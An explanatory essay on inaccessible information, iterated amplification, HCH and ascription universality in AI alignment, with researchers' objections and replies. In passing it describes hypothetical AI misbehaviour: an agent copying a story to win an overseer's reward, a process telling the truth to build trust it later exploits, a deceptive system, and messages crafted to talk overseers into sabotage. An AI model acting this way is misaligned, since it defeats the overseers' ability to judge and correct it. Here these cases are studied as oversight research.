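# Inaccessible Information and the Limits of Iterated Amplification

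## What inaccessible information is and what an extra level of assistance adds

Inaccessible information is knowledge that an AI model has picked up in training but that its trainers can neither check for themselves nor reliably get the model to report. Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to build AI systems that try to do what people want), introduced the term in 2020. Some years earlier, Christiano had proposed iterated amplification, a training method in which a person works with AI assistants, a new assistant learns to match what the assisted person can do, and the cycle repeats. Each cycle should enable the person to judge harder questions. Enough cycles might make everything a model knows accessible to the person, or some of it might stay inaccessible however long the process ran.

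Christiano's standard example is a model that predicts what a woman called Alice will say next. Its trainers can check it, since they only have to wait for Alice to speak. A good predictor probably also contains some picture of what Alice is thinking, because her thoughts cause her words. Nobody can hold that picture up against the thoughts themselves, and the training gives the model no reason to put it into words. The trainers can get at it only sideways, for instance by asking the model what Alice would say in a range of different situations. ("Know" is a loose word here. It means roughly that the model has worked out something that tracks the fact and uses it to make predictions.)

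Many other facts come in such pairs. People can tell whether they are coughing, but not what their immune system is doing. They can see what a computer screen displays without knowing whether an intruder controls the computer, and they can notice that an argument convinces them without knowing whether it is correct. The hidden fact helps explain the visible one, so tracking both can help a model trained only on the visible one. Scientific theories are also hidden in this sense, but they did not worry Christiano much because they are usually simple enough to write down. He was more worried about cases that resemble intuition. For example, a programmer may feel that some code will be hard to maintain, but have no evidence to offer except that such feelings have often been right before.

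### The definition, and how to build the set in stages

Christiano defines accessible information as the smallest set of facts closed under two rules. The first, direct checking, makes a fact accessible if a person can check it given other accessible facts. The second, transfer, makes a fact Y accessible if the simplest model that provides some accessible information X also provides Y. Everything outside the set is inaccessible.

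Information can be more or less checkable, but Christiano simplified by asking only whether trainers could test it even once during training, including by experiment. If trainers can put Alice in randomly chosen situations, they can check statistically what she would do in them, but not what she would do in a situation nobody can create.

Transfer is the less reliable rule. If the simplest model that predicts the next day is a complete physical simulation, the same simulation can also predict a year ahead. Christiano called this sort of transfer "kind of dicey" and left open whether long-range predictions are accessible. Transfer looked even less promising for Alice's thoughts. A model may do nearly all the computation needed to infer a thought but still lack what Christiano called the "last mile", the extra machinery that turns an internal representation into an English description. Predicting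 speech doesn't require that machinery, so the simplest predictor will not contain it.

A commenter on the original essay objected that the simplest model might well give false answers wherever nobody can check. Christiano replied that transfer counts only if the answers are right, or are at least real evidence, so a model that gives Neptune's weight as 100 kg has not made that weight accessible. The commenter answered that trainers who cannot tell correct transfer from incorrect transfer have not gained much. That seems right, and it means the definition oddly allows a fact to be accessible without anyone being able to know that it is.

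In the same exchange, Christiano gave a second version, which he described as more formal and less correct. It treats each question as a function *f* from possible worlds to answers. A function *f\** is accessible if someone can check a claimed value of it with the help of oracles for other accessible functions. It is also accessible if there is some encoding *R* of questions, and some label *r\**, such that the simplest rule taking *R(f)* to the true answer for every accessible *f* also takes *r\** to the true answer for *f\**. This second condition means that the simplest rule fitted to all the questions with accessible answers also gets the new question right.

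"The smallest set closed under two rules" sounds forbidding, but one can build the set from the bottom up. Let S₀ hold whatever the trainers can check with no help from other facts. Let Sₖ₊₁ hold everything in Sₖ, plus every fact they can check by using Sₖ, plus every fact that transfers from something in Sₖ. The accessible set is the union of all the stages:

S = S₀ ∪ S₁ ∪ S₂ ∪ …

The union of the stages is closed, meaning that no check or training run that uses only facts in the union can produce a fact outside it. Each check or training run uses only finitely many facts, so if they are all in the union, they are all in some stage Sₖ, and the result is in Sₖ₊₁. The union is also the smallest closed set, because any closed set must contain S₀, therefore S₁, and so on.

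So every accessible fact has a stage number, and an inaccessible fact is missing from every stage, which means it stays out of reach after any number of checks. This is a much stronger condition than being out of reach for a person who has had, say, three rounds of help, since a fourth round might be enough.

People who discuss the subject easily switch between the two meanings, which can make the main question look settled when it isn't. If "inaccessible" describes information that even an assisted person can't check, then by definition more assistance can't reach it. Whether a model has any such information still needs an argument.

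The related term "latent" has a different meaning. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) call a variable latent when the party asking the questions cannot observe it directly, so the same variable can be latent for one party and observable for another. Their example is Neptune. Astronomers had inferred the planet's existence and position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, but it remained latent for all of them until Johann Galle found it with a telescope in September 1846, one degree from the calculated position. Better tools can therefore make latent facts observable. Friedl and colleagues think tools will probably never do this for every fact of interest, but they do not prove it.

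Their other example is more relevant to amplification. A drone streams its camera images and laser range measurements to a human operator, who sees all the drone's data but cannot interpret the laser measurements. The drone can therefore determine what is in front of it far better than the operator can. The operator lacks only the ability to draw conclusions from the data, which amplification is meant to supply.

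### One round of assistance

In 2016, Christiano explained amplification using the question of whether table salt or table sugar is more water-soluble. If an assistant, A, doesn't know, a person with access to A has a limited time to give a better answer, twenty seconds in the example and perhaps eight hours in reality.

The person first asks A how to measure solubility, and learns that it is measured by how much of a substance dissolves in a fixed quantity of water. The person then asks how much salt and how much sugar dissolve in a litre, and A answers 360 grams and 2 kilograms. The person concludes that sugar is about six times as soluble as salt. Christiano wrote A⁺ for the combined system, and A⁺(Q) is the answer the person has reached when time runs out.

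The assistant already had both numbers, and the person thought to compare them. The round produced an answer that neither number gives alone, without anyone running an experiment. If A had been wrong about the sugar, A⁺ would have been wrong too, unless the person had some other way to catch the mistake. A round of amplification adds thinking and organisation, but it adds observations only if the person also has instruments to use.

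A⁺ is slow and expensive because each question requires a person and several calls to A. To reduce the time and expense, the trainers use distillation. They collect questions and A⁺'s answers, then train a new, faster model to answer directly. That model becomes the next assistant. An assistant's level is the number of rounds of amplification and distillation used to produce it, and the unaided person is level 0.

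*Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, a summary of the scheme by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, writes H for the person and A[n] for the assistant after n rounds:

A[0] = Distill(H)

A[n+1] = Distill(Amplify(H, A[n]))

The person H is the same throughout, and only the assistants change. Cotra compares the loop with AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program that taught itself the board game Go. Its neural network proposes moves quickly. In the amplification step, a slow search runs the network many times and finds better moves than the network would have picked alone. In the distillation step, the network is then trained to predict what the search will choose.

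The analogy breaks down in one important way. Go has rules that settle who won, but amplification has no outside score. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) says plainly that the standard for a good answer lies only in how the person splits questions up and puts the answers together. If the loop drifts, therefore, no final result will reveal it.

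### Repeating the round

Christiano and colleagues ran the loop on five toy problems, with a hard-coded program standing in for the person. One problem clearly shows what a level adds. The task is to find where a given item ends up after k shuffles of 64 items, all by the same fixed rule, for k up to 63. The program can look up the effect of a single shuffle. For anything longer, it splits the problem in half. To follow an item through 40 shuffles, it asks where the item goes after 20, then where it goes from there after 20 more. If k is odd, it looks up one extra shuffle at the end.

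With a single split and no assistant, the program can handle two or three shuffles. With an assistant that can handle three, it can handle seven. If the rounds ran one after another, the limit at level n would be 2ⁿ⁺² − 1, which gives 3, 7, 15, 31 and 63 for levels 0 to 4. The question about 40 shuffles is therefore out of reach at level 3 but can be answered at level 4. It was never inaccessible in Christiano's 2020 sense, because a later level can answer it.

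In the experiments, the assistant trained continuously rather than in separate rounds. Its training answers came from a helped version of itself, which improved as the assistant did. It learned all five tasks almost as fast as a model trained on the true answers, but used about twice the computation per question because the slower combined system had to produce the training answers. The method needed only 6,000 to 24,000 calls to the hard-coded program, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct examples, because splitting a problem is easier to learn than solving it.

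Each step lost some accuracy. The assistant was always slightly less accurate than the helped system it was copying, and the helped system was slightly less accurate on problems one split deeper, because a correct answer there depends on several correct subanswers. The loss did no serious harm over the five splits of the shuffling task, but no one knows how large it would be over fifty. The splitting was also done by a hard-coded program, so the results don't show whether people can split up the questions they care about.

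The team that an assistant imitates grows quickly with each round. A commenter on *Iterated Distillation and Amplification* calculated that if each person consults two assistants and the first assistant is a rock, the assistant after n rounds imitates a group of 2ⁿ − 1 people. If the first assistant imitates a person instead, the group has 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1 people, which is 2,047 at level 10. If each person consults ten assistants rather than two, the group at level 10 has about eleven billion people. Training performs only one split per round, so it never assembles such a team. It relies on distillation to have taught the current assistant to do the work of all the earlier splits, though the assistant may by then solve the problem in a quite different way.

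HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", is the limit as the number of levels goes to infinity. Christiano defined it in 2016 through a man called Hugh who has a question-answering machine. The machine answers every question exactly as Hugh would if he had access to the machine. Hugh therefore consults a copy of himself, who consults another copy, and so on without end. Nobody could build HCH, but it is a useful reference point because if HCH cannot do something, then no finite level can either, at least if extra levels never make matters worse.

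In the comments on *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018), a reposting of Christiano's definition, the reader cousin_it pointed out that many different machines might satisfy the definition, some of them weird. For example, if Hugh always repeats the machine's output, then any machine answers as Hugh would, and the definition doesn't single one out. Christiano's 2016 account of amplification avoids this problem by starting with a person who has no assistant and adding levels. Under some mild assumptions, that sequence converges to one limit, and this is the sense of HCH that matters for questions about levels.

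### Three questions that look like one

The question "Can iterated amplification reach everything a model knows?" has at least three meanings, and a person can consistently answer yes to one and no to another.

One question is whether, for a given model M and any fact M knows, there is some level n, however large, at which the assisted person can get that fact. *Iterated Distillation and Amplification* lists a broad version of this claim among the conditions the scheme needs: above some threshold of general ability, a person with unlimited memory, time and assistants could eventually solve any problem that an arbitrarily intelligent system could solve, and at least some human experts are above the threshold. The summary contains no argument for this assumption, and a reader asked in the comments whether any research addressed it.

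Another question is whether the assisted person at level n has all the information that the particular model they train and judge at that level has. Being cleverer than the model overall is not enough. If the model has one decisive piece of information about a proposed plan that the person has missed, the person will misjudge the plan, whatever else they know.

Suppose every fact that the level-n model knows becomes available to the assisted person at level n + 5. Every fact then becomes available eventually, but the person never catches up, because at every step they are judging a model that is five levels ahead. Worse, the model they have misjudged becomes an assistant in the next round, so it is not obvious that later levels would make facts available as supposed.

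The opposite combination is also possible. Assistants that learn only from what assisted people say might never know anything those people don't, so each level would keep up easily. But a different model, trained directly on raw data, could know things that no level ever reaches.

In *Towards formalizing universality* (2019), Christiano explains that no single question-answering system can be better informed than every computation, because some computations embody arbitrarily sophisticated beliefs. He therefore asked for a family of systems, with one system A[C] for each computation C. Each A[C] must be at least as well informed as C while being only slightly more powerful than it, a property he named "ascription universality". A system at level 7 therefore doesn't have to understand a model that belongs at level 12.

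The words "only slightly more powerful" raise the last question, which is how much computation the method needs. A safety method is competitive if using it takes little more computation than training and running the same AI without it. It is easy to claim that amplification can reach a piece of information if it may use a team of eleven billion, or HCH. In the toy experiments it only doubled the computation, which is somewhat encouraging. But a network trained on the true answers could also learn every task in those experiments, so it was already clear that a fast model could learn the skill. In her summary, Cotra expects the finished assistant to take no more computation to run than any other trained model, but leaves open how much its training would take.

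*Prizes for ELK proposals*, a contest announcement from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that Christiano founded, also gives a reason to expect the extra assistance to require a lot of computation. Gradient descent, which adjusts a neural network bit by bit to reduce its errors, can build certain kinds of understanding that a process of inquiry humans can follow might not be able to build with similar computing resources. If so, the assisted person could eventually learn every fact but always learn it late.

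None of this has been tried in practice. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes iterated amplification as one of several approaches to scalable oversight, the study of how a weaker overseer can supervise a stronger system. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), there is no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols in production.

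### Why it matters, and who thinks what

Much of today's AI training depends on people judging what the systems produce. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) describes the danger that, once systems become too capable for people to judge reliably, this feedback may reward behaviour that only looks good. If extra levels of assistance always make reliable judgment possible again, people can keep steering stronger systems. But if some information stays inaccessible at every level, it might include whether a plan would leave people well off or only appear to.

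There are four views on how much extra levels of assistance can reach, and Christiano has contributed to all of them. The most hopeful is that enough levels can reach everything that matters, so the task is to show that HCH, or something close to it, is universal in the sense of the 2019 essay. Another is that some knowledge stays out of reach at every level, behind what Christiano calls an obstruction. By 2020 he held this view. He doubted that amplification could be a complete solution on its own and expected that there would eventually be knowledge it never produces.

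Another approach, ARC's project of eliciting latent knowledge (the "ELK" of the contest), aims to map the model's picture of the world onto a human one, so that trainers can read the remaining inaccessible information from inside the model instead of getting answers that merely please them. The remaining view is that people can leave some of this information unread. *Introduction to inaccessible information* attributes to Christiano the argument that an imperfect translation may do no further harm, provided that the AI can compete with rivals and the consequences for people are accessible. A person might never understand what an exotic nanobot is but could still have an AI that prevents it from harming people.

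## The view that enough levels can reach everything that matters

The hopeful view draws on an analogy with computers. In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing described a single machine that can do the work of any other, given a description of that machine. It is only modestly slower than the original, because it has to keep looking up what the original would do next. Christiano hoped that something similar holds for people with assistants. A large enough team might be able to follow any reasoning that works, even if no member could follow all of it.

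Part of this view is easy to accept, because a patient clerk with enough paper can run any program by hand. A team of clerks can therefore run a chess program and write down its move. But they may have no idea why the move is good, or that the program has found a forced win. *Towards formalizing universality* is about the harder task of learning what the program has found. In it, Christiano asks whether large teams can do this or whether there are "kinds of reasoning that work but which humans fundamentally can't understand".

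A yes would go a long way towards solving the problem of supervision. Suppose an overseer scores each action by how good the overseer expects it to be, and training produces an agent that always picks the action with the higher score. If the agent picks a₁ over a₂, then the overseer expects a₁ to be better. This is no comfort if the agent knows something about a₁ that the overseer doesn't. An agent that has to write a new story might copy one from an obscure book, and an overseer who can't search every book would reward it. But if the overseer knows everything the agent knows, including where the story came from, there is no such gap to exploit. (The argument assumes that the agent keeps choosing the higher-scoring action after training ends, which universality alone doesn't guarantee.)

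### Ascribing beliefs to a program

To compare what two systems know, Christiano first needs to define what each one believes. For the question-answering system A, he uses the answers it gives. If A says there are probably infinitely many twin primes (pairs of primes that differ by two), then A believes that. This method suits a system that people intend to use by asking it questions, though it would fail for a Spanish speaker questioned in English or for a liar.

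C, the computation that A has to keep up with, may not answer questions at all, so Christiano allows many methods for working out what it knows. One is to treat C as pursuing a goal. For example, an observer who sees C's move in a chess position can assume that C is trying to win and infer what it must believe about the position. Another is to look at how C's output depends on the facts. If C outputs 1 for the number 113327, and would have output 0 if that number had not been prime, then C "knows" that it is prime. Christiano wasn't sure that anyone could make this method precise, because it requires saying what would have happened if a fact of arithmetic had been different. Observers can also apply these methods to any part of C, such as a component that arranges data in memory and so has "beliefs" about how the rest of the program will use the data.

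Christiano requires A to be at least as well informed as C under every reasonable method. He acknowledges that "reasonable" is the least precise word in the definition, but the idea is that the method must not do the hard work itself. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who summarised Christiano's posts, gave the example of a program that answers "yes" to everything. It answers "yes" when asked whether Fermat's Last Theorem is true, but that doesn't mean it knows the theorem is true.

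One commenter doubted that this could work. They had argued elsewhere that nobody can in general deduce an agent's preferences from its behaviour, even by favouring simple explanations, because the same behaviour fits many combinations of preferences and mistakes. Beliefs seemed to have the same problem. A chess program that loses its queen may be trying to win with a false belief about the position, or trying to lose with a true one. An observer who settles on one reading is assuming what the program believes, because its behaviour fits both.

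Christiano doesn't appear to have answered this commenter directly, but he gave a relevant reply to another reader, who asked whether a program that adds two numbers has beliefs about the rules of addition. Christiano said he wasn't assuming there was a fact of the matter. He said one could even ascribe to the program beliefs about which operations please God without harm, because A can easily do better than beliefs that C has done no work to make accurate.

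That answers half of the objection, because A doesn't need the one true reading of C if it can match every reading. But someone still has to decide which readings count. A list that is too short may omit the reading under which C is planning something harmful, while one that is too long may include readings in which the knowledge comes from the interpreter rather than from C, and no A could match them all.

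### The dominance condition

One system can be better informed than another without having a closer estimate of every quantity, a standard that no system could meet. Even true information can move an estimate away from the truth. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of rain at 30%, learns that the air pressure is high, and lowers the estimate to 10%. If it then rains, the new estimate was further from the truth, even though the forecaster was better informed when making it.

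Christiano instead defines "better informed" from the point of view of an observer who has beliefs of their own. The first system's beliefs dominate the second's if, for every bounded quantity X and every "nice" property Φ,

E[X | Φ(E₁, E₂)] = E[E₁[X] | Φ(E₁, E₂)]

Here E stands for the observer's expectations. E₁ and E₂ are the expectations of the two systems, each like an infinite table with a number for every quantity. E₁[X] is the first system's estimate of X. Φ(E₁, E₂) is a piece of information about the two tables, for instance that the first table's probability of rain is between 79% and 81%. "Nice" means roughly that Φ is simple to define and that, whenever it holds, finitely many entries known to finite precision are enough to confirm it.

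The left side is therefore the observer's best estimate of X after learning something about both systems. The right side is the estimate the observer then expects the first system to give. If the two are always equal, nothing the observer could learn about the second system would justify departing from the first system's estimate.

A small example shows what the condition rules out. Let X be 1 if it rains tomorrow and 0 if it doesn't, so the expectation of X is the probability of rain. The observer starts at 50%. Two instruments each forecast correctly 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. Each system has read a different instrument, and both estimate an 80% chance of rain. An observer who learns both estimates should move to about 94%, since the odds are 0.8 × 0.8 to 0.2 × 0.2, or 16 to 1. The first system's estimate is still 80%, so it doesn't dominate the second. But if the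 first system had read both instruments, its estimate would be about 94%, and an observer who knew this would have no reason to change that figure after learning the second system's estimate.

The condition requires the observer to adopt the first system's estimates even over their own earlier opinion. It also depends on how each system produces its estimates. If two programs produce identical tables, one by careful calculation and the other because somebody typed in a lucky guess, the observer may trust only the one that calculated. This is why the view concerns everything that *matters*. If two programs print opposite answers to an unsolved problem, one is right, but the first system doesn't have to learn anything from it, because there was no reason to believe it.

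Christiano wasn't certain that this was exactly the right condition. It is especially tricky when X is about the systems themselves, for example whether the first system will give X a probability below one half. He thought a continuity requirement like the one built into "nice" was the weakest condition that might avoid such paradoxes.

A epistemically dominates C if the beliefs that A states dominate the beliefs that every reasonable method ascribes to C. A family of systems A[C] is ascription universal if A[C] epistemically dominates C for every computation C.

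### How much larger the answerer must be

Since some computations embody arbitrarily sophisticated beliefs, A[C] has to grow with C. How fast it grows matters as much as its catching up. When a reader asked how much simpler C had to be, Christiano gave the target that max-HCH with a budget of kn should dominate max-HCH with a budget of n, for some constant k greater than 1. Max-HCH is a variant of HCH in which perfect search supplies the people with the best available answers. For ordinary HCH, he hoped that a budget of kn plus some helpful advice would dominate a budget of n without advice.

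If k were 3, overseeing a computation that uses a million units of compute would take three million units. If the compute needed for oversight grew with the square of n instead, it would take a trillion. Enough levels would still reach everything in the second case, but they would need too much compute for anyone to run them.

Christiano distinguishes two versions of the hope. In the idealized version, A[C] depends only on how complex C is and relies on a perfect search. One design uses HCH to compute two functions, Info and Answer. For a question Q, the search goes through every possible string of advice about as long as a description of C and picks a\*, the string with the highest usefulness rating under Info. HCH then computes Answer(Q, a\*). The candidates include a description of C, so the search can return it, perhaps with notes on how to read it. Because the search is perfect, the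 people in HCH don't have to find the right idea, only recognise and use it. The danger is that they will give the highest rating to the most persuasive advice rather than the most accurate.

The practical version has no perfect search, so A[C] uses C as a hint. Usually C is the process of training a neural network and then running it on new inputs. The assistants might train alongside the network, share its internal state, or look up individual examples in its training data. Christiano didn't expect any practical version to be universal unless the corresponding idealized one was. He also thought none of his practical suggestions would plausibly work without some additional mechanism.

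Hubinger (2019), in *Nuances with ascription universality*, explains why C has to include the training. Suppose an enormous table replaced a system that deceives its programmers, and listed what that system would have said to every question. The table would give the same deceptive answers, but an observer who looked inside it would find no hidden beliefs, because the table does no thinking. Real networks aren't lookup tables, but distillation could produce something similar if a powerful amplified system shaped a simpler one to behave badly without leaving any plan inside it. Christiano agreed that the target should be the process that produced the table. This makes the practical version harder to achieve, because tools that reveal everything inside a finished network would not be enough.

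Hubinger also describes universality as a property of a single system whose stated beliefs contain as much information as any other way of ascribing beliefs to it. Christiano thought this was probably the better approach in the long run, though harder to use for some of his arguments. A reader raised a problem for it in *What is the connection between these two definitions of ascription universality?* A streetlight that turns on when it gets dark seems to qualify, because if its "statement" is that it is dark outside, it contains no further information. But a streetlight could not serve as an overseer, which has to know what C knows as well as report its own beliefs honestly.

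### Four kinds of reasoning to keep up with

Christiano tested this hope on four kinds of computation. In the first three, C searches through programs until it finds one, f, that correctly answers a set of past questions, and then uses f to answer new ones. This is a simplified picture of machine learning. f's past accuracy gives people a reason to trust it, so A can't dismiss whatever else f has computed.

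Suppose f works by deduction, starting from a few axioms, such as the rules of poker and the claim that Bob's eyes tend to twitch when he is lying, and drawing conclusions in short steps. HCH can follow the steps, since a person could take each one, and see that the axioms would make the past answers likely. Bayes' rule favours hypotheses that predicted what happened, so the axioms are probably true, and HCH can use them to draw every conclusion that f draws.

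**Physical modelling.** Suppose f sets up a physical situation, simulates it and reads the answer off the result. HCH can again see that the model of the physics fits the past data. But the simulation may contain much more than its answers. If it tracks every atom in a room where Alice and Bob are talking, one could reasonably ascribe to it many beliefs about Alice and Bob, but those beliefs are all encoded as positions of atoms.

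To recover them, HCH would search for what Christiano calls "bridging" hypotheses, which link facts at one level of description to facts at another. One might be that a certain arrangement of atoms means Alice is angry. If it explains other things people know, such as why she raised her voice or left early, it gains support as any scientific claim does. Christiano hoped that finding the bridge wouldn't be much harder than finding the physics. The simulation had to answer questions about ordinary events to succeed in training, so f must already contain part of the link between atoms and events.

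But it contains only the part that the training questions required. If those questions were all about what Alice says, f has to link atoms to speech but can leave her thoughts untranslated. Christiano worried about this "last mile" in 2020, and in the 2019 version the search for bridges has to supply the missing translation.

The third example, alien reasoning, is a forecaster whose method no person would naturally use. Each day it fills in a square matrix M to estimate the probability that the stock market will go up. Row and column i correspond to a property X(i) that is either true (1) or false (0), and X(0) is the property that the market goes up. The entry M(i, j) is supposed to be the probability that X(i) and X(j) are both true, but nothing in the program indicates this or identifies the properties.

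The entries must satisfy several constraints. If the context shows that X(i) is true, then M(i, j) must equal M(j, j), because "both are true" then means the same as "X(j) is true". If X(i) and X(j) together imply X(k), then M(i, j) can't exceed M(i, k). The matrix must also be positive semidefinite, which ensures that no weighted sum of the properties has a negative expected square. Among the matrices that satisfy these constraints, f picks the one with the largest log determinant and outputs its entry M(0, 0).

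With two properties, one can do this by hand. Let X(1) be something known to be true, so that M(1, 1) = 1, and let p be the unknown chance that the market rises. The first constraint makes both off-diagonal entries equal to p as well. The determinant is p × 1 − p × p, or p(1 − p), which is largest at p = ½. With no other information, the forecaster therefore gives 50%, which is sensible. With ten thousand properties, nobody could see from the matrix why the forecaster gave a particular answer.

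There is a mathematical argument for why this method should give accurate beliefs, but Christiano doesn't think a universal reasoner can count on finding it. Finding such an argument might be much harder than finding f, and a version people could understand might be much longer than f. He also expects many good methods to have no clean argument for them. HCH therefore has to learn from the forecaster's record, much as people trusted aspirin before they knew how it worked.

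It is easy to show from the record that M(0, 0) is a good forecast, but much harder to show what row 4,127 refers to and whether to believe it. HCH would search for a correspondence between rows and properties of the world, then compare two kinds of explanation for the forecaster's success. The first is that a person who uses this correspondence, imposes the constraints and maximises the log determinant will get good predictions. The second is that the world itself tends to be in states that, under this correspondence, are described by matrices with a high log determinant. The second explains both why the constraints match known facts and why the forecasts come true, which the first leaves as separate coincidences. If that makes the second simpler, it starts with a higher probability, and HCH ends up believing the whole matrix.

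Christiano called this discussion "pretty speculative", and it has a weak joint. The forecasts that people can check don't distinguish "this process produces true statements" from "this process produces true statements where people can check". Both hypotheses fit the record perfectly, so only their starting probabilities separate them. In a later exchange, a reader worried that the second might end up at almost 50%, which would be alarming in a scheme that relies on many such judgments in succession. (Even at 90% confidence each, ten independent judgments are all correct only about 35% of the time.)

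Christiano questioned the 50% and replied that such a mistake is usually not catastrophic. It becomes catastrophic if the process is deliberately telling the truth to earn trust that it will later exploit. In that case, he said, something is happening inside the process that its output doesn't reveal, and dominating the process requires knowing about it. This is true by definition, but it means the argument from track records can't establish dominance in the most dangerous case. HCH would need some other way to find out what the process is doing.

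In the last example, C contains a process f that invents a new method g and uses it with little testing, as a programmer may trust code mostly because they understand why it should work. g has hardly any track record, so HCH can't learn to trust it from past results. But if HCH already dominates f, it knows whatever justifies f's use of g. It can then draw on f's knowledge as well as its own when it tries to dominate g, and repeat the process if g invents something else. Christiano was tentatively optimistic about such chains, but much more worried about methods that work for no reason anyone can state.

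### The observer's knowledge

Dominance is defined relative to an observer, and several commenters noticed an awkward consequence of this. If the observer has just thought of a random number, they won't defer to A about it unless A knows the number too. Christiano's own example was that a debate he judged might be universal from his point of view, but a debate judged by Alice couldn't be unless he believed Alice knew everything he knew.

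A commenter proposed a repair that would let the observer depart from A's estimate, as long as extra information about the two systems added nothing once the observer knew that estimate. A reply gave a counterexample. Suppose only the observer knows whether a bit Y is 0 or 1, and only A knows two quantities, Z₀ and Z₁. Let X be Z₀ if Y is 0 and Z₁ if Y is 1. If A knows that Z₀ is 10 and Z₁ is 20, but thinks Y is equally likely to be 0 or 1, it estimates X at 15. An observer who knows that Y is 0, and who then learns what A thinks of Z₀, should estimate X at 10. The extra information has helped, so the repaired condition fails too.

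Another objection is that the observer may be too easy to satisfy, since someone may expect no trouble only out of ignorance. Christiano answered that the argument for worrying about AI rests on people's expectation that something bad will happen, so a method that removes this expectation answers the argument, though it doesn't rule out every accident. The observer also has to keep trusting A[C] after learning any suitable fact about A[C] and C. For example, if C designs a computer with a back door that will actually work, A[C] is supposed to know about the back door. C might still succeed through a lucky assumption that A[C] thought foolish. If someone tries thousands of computations until one gets lucky, universality has to apply to the whole search.

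The dependence on an observer causes more trouble once the people inside HCH know less than the people judging it. There is a good reason to limit the people inside, which is to protect them from what Christiano calls "attacks" in *universality and security amplification*. These are messages that cause a normally cooperative person to stop cooperating, such as a clever argument for sabotage. Consulting ten copies of the same person doesn't help, because the argument would persuade all ten. Christiano instead proposes breaking every question into pieces too simple to carry an attack. He felt fairly safe assuming that 100 million randomly generated queries would contain no attack on a careful person, and quite unsafe assuming the same of 10³⁰ queries.

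But some abilities are lost when a task is broken into smaller parts. Wei Dai, a frequent commenter on Christiano's work, gave translation as an example. A person who has learned French from many examples may be able to translate a sentence only by reading it and seeing what comes to mind. Christiano proposed to break the task up anyway and accept the loss of ability. After enough rounds, the overseer might not know French at all and could only recommend a dictionary. He called this an "impoverished overseer", able to answer only the billion or so most common queries.

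The view then depends on whether enough copies of this overseer could still reason about anything. If so, a giant table of human answers to simple questions would be a "core" for all reasoning, and using the table enough times would produce arbitrarily sophisticated behaviour. The system would have to learn French from its surroundings. Christiano noted that some core must exist if people are universal at all, since every question a person can put into words in a lifetime could serve as one. The hard part is finding a small core. If amplification works well, he thought it about equally likely to use a core that people understand or a messy one learned from human behaviour.

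An observer who knows French can't regard this overseer as universal, so the judge must take an impoverished point of view too. Christiano suggested imagining a proof that a person who knew little chemistry would expect an AI to do good. He thought most people should be fairly pleased with such a proof, though the AI might cause a disaster that any chemist would have foreseen. He attributed the oddity to a deficient definition. A better one would specify directly when a belief is justified, but philosophers have long worked on that problem without finding an answer good enough for this purpose.

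### Ramanujan and the cost of understanding

One challenge to this view concerns the Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan, who found nearly 3,900 results in a short life and often couldn't explain how. *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* describes a puzzle about a street with houses numbered from 1 to n, where n is between 50 and 500 and the numbers to the left of one house add up to the same total as the numbers to its right. Ramanujan immediately gave a continued fraction that solved all problems of this kind, and said the answer had simply come to mind.

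Checking an answer is easy. With 288 houses, the house numbers on each side of number 204 add up to 20,706. The post accepts that explicit reasoning in words can verify Ramanujan's results, as later mathematicians have done for nearly all of them, but doubts that it can reproduce the intuitions that led to them. If an AI theorem-prover thought as Ramanujan did, HCH might have to reproduce such intuitions to dominate it.

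Christiano argues elsewhere that a universal reasoner may use an intuition simply because it works. If Ramanujan's hunches about theorems have usually been right, HCH can cite that record as a reason to believe the next one. HCH needs to do more only if the hunches also reflect other facts that nobody can check against the same record. HCH also doesn't have to understand every detail of a model. Linear regression, which fits a straight line to data, probably contains no knowledge that its user lacks, even though it finds the line much faster.

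This seems to answer the objection that HCH could never match Ramanujan, but not the objection about how much computation it would need. A commenter on the post pointed out that working out how an opaque program succeeds might take far more than a constant multiple of the computation the program itself uses. For a Ramanujan-like prover, it might require a new theory of how to assign probabilities to unproved mathematical statements. Another commenter suggested that, for some purposes, HCH could reject anything it couldn't understand within kn steps. That would be safer, but it would mean giving up the prover, and a rival who kept it would have the advantage.

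No one seems to have proved or refuted universality. Christiano hoped to combine the statistical arguments and the argument about self-designing processes into a tight case, but the four examples remain sketches. Nobody could prove the claim in its present form, because it doesn't specify exactly which beliefs it is reasonable to ascribe to a computation. Refuting it is difficult for the same reason. If someone found a computation that HCH couldn't match, a defender could reply that the beliefs in question weren't reasonable to ascribe.

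Shah suggested a reason for hope that doesn't depend on the definition. In response to Christiano's 2020 essay on inaccessible information, he wrote that he often thinks about solving alignment by approximating what a person would say after thinking for a long time. This approach assumes that habits of thought that serve people well over an hour would still serve them well over a thousand years. Shah thought it reasonably likely that AI systems would inherit this property. If so, the main danger would be that an AI used its reasoning for the wrong goals, rather than that it knew things people could never learn.

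The history of mathematics and science gives some support to the assumption, since people have built on one another's reasoning for centuries without it becoming unreliable. But they could test many of the steps by experiment or proof. A person thinking alone for a thousand years, or a team of assistants imitating such a person, would have fewer such tests, and none for questions that nobody can check.

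## The view that some knowledge stays out of reach at every level

Christiano began looking for the limits of amplification almost as soon as he proposed it. In *Capability amplification* (2019), a repost of an October 2016 essay, he defined what it would mean for repeated amplification to get stuck and gave a small example in which it does. By 2020 he expected real AI systems to have the same problem.

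### Reachability and obstructions

The 2016 essay is about policies, which are complete rules for what to do in response to each input. An assistant that answers questions is one kind of policy. Some policies are fast enough for trainers to use as assistants, such as any that a ten-layer neural network can compute. Christiano wrote A ⪰ B to mean that people would be at least as happy with A as with B in any situation they expect to come up. As before, A⁺ is the slow system in which a person works with A.

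A fast policy C is reachable from A if A⁺ ⪰ C, or if some fast policy B is reachable from A and C is reachable from B. Trainers can therefore get from A to C by repeatedly amplifying the current policy and training a fast policy no better than the result. They start from ∅, a policy that does nothing. Amplifying ∅ gives the unaided person, and ideally every fast policy would be reachable from ∅.

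Christiano thought each step was feasible because the trainers only have to improve on a policy they already have, and because they can take up to a day to do what the old policy did in a second. Shah doubted that having a policy to start from helped much. If one could efficiently turn any weak policy into a stronger one, one could start from a neural network with random weights and keep improving it until the whole problem was solved. The extra time seemed to him a more real advantage.

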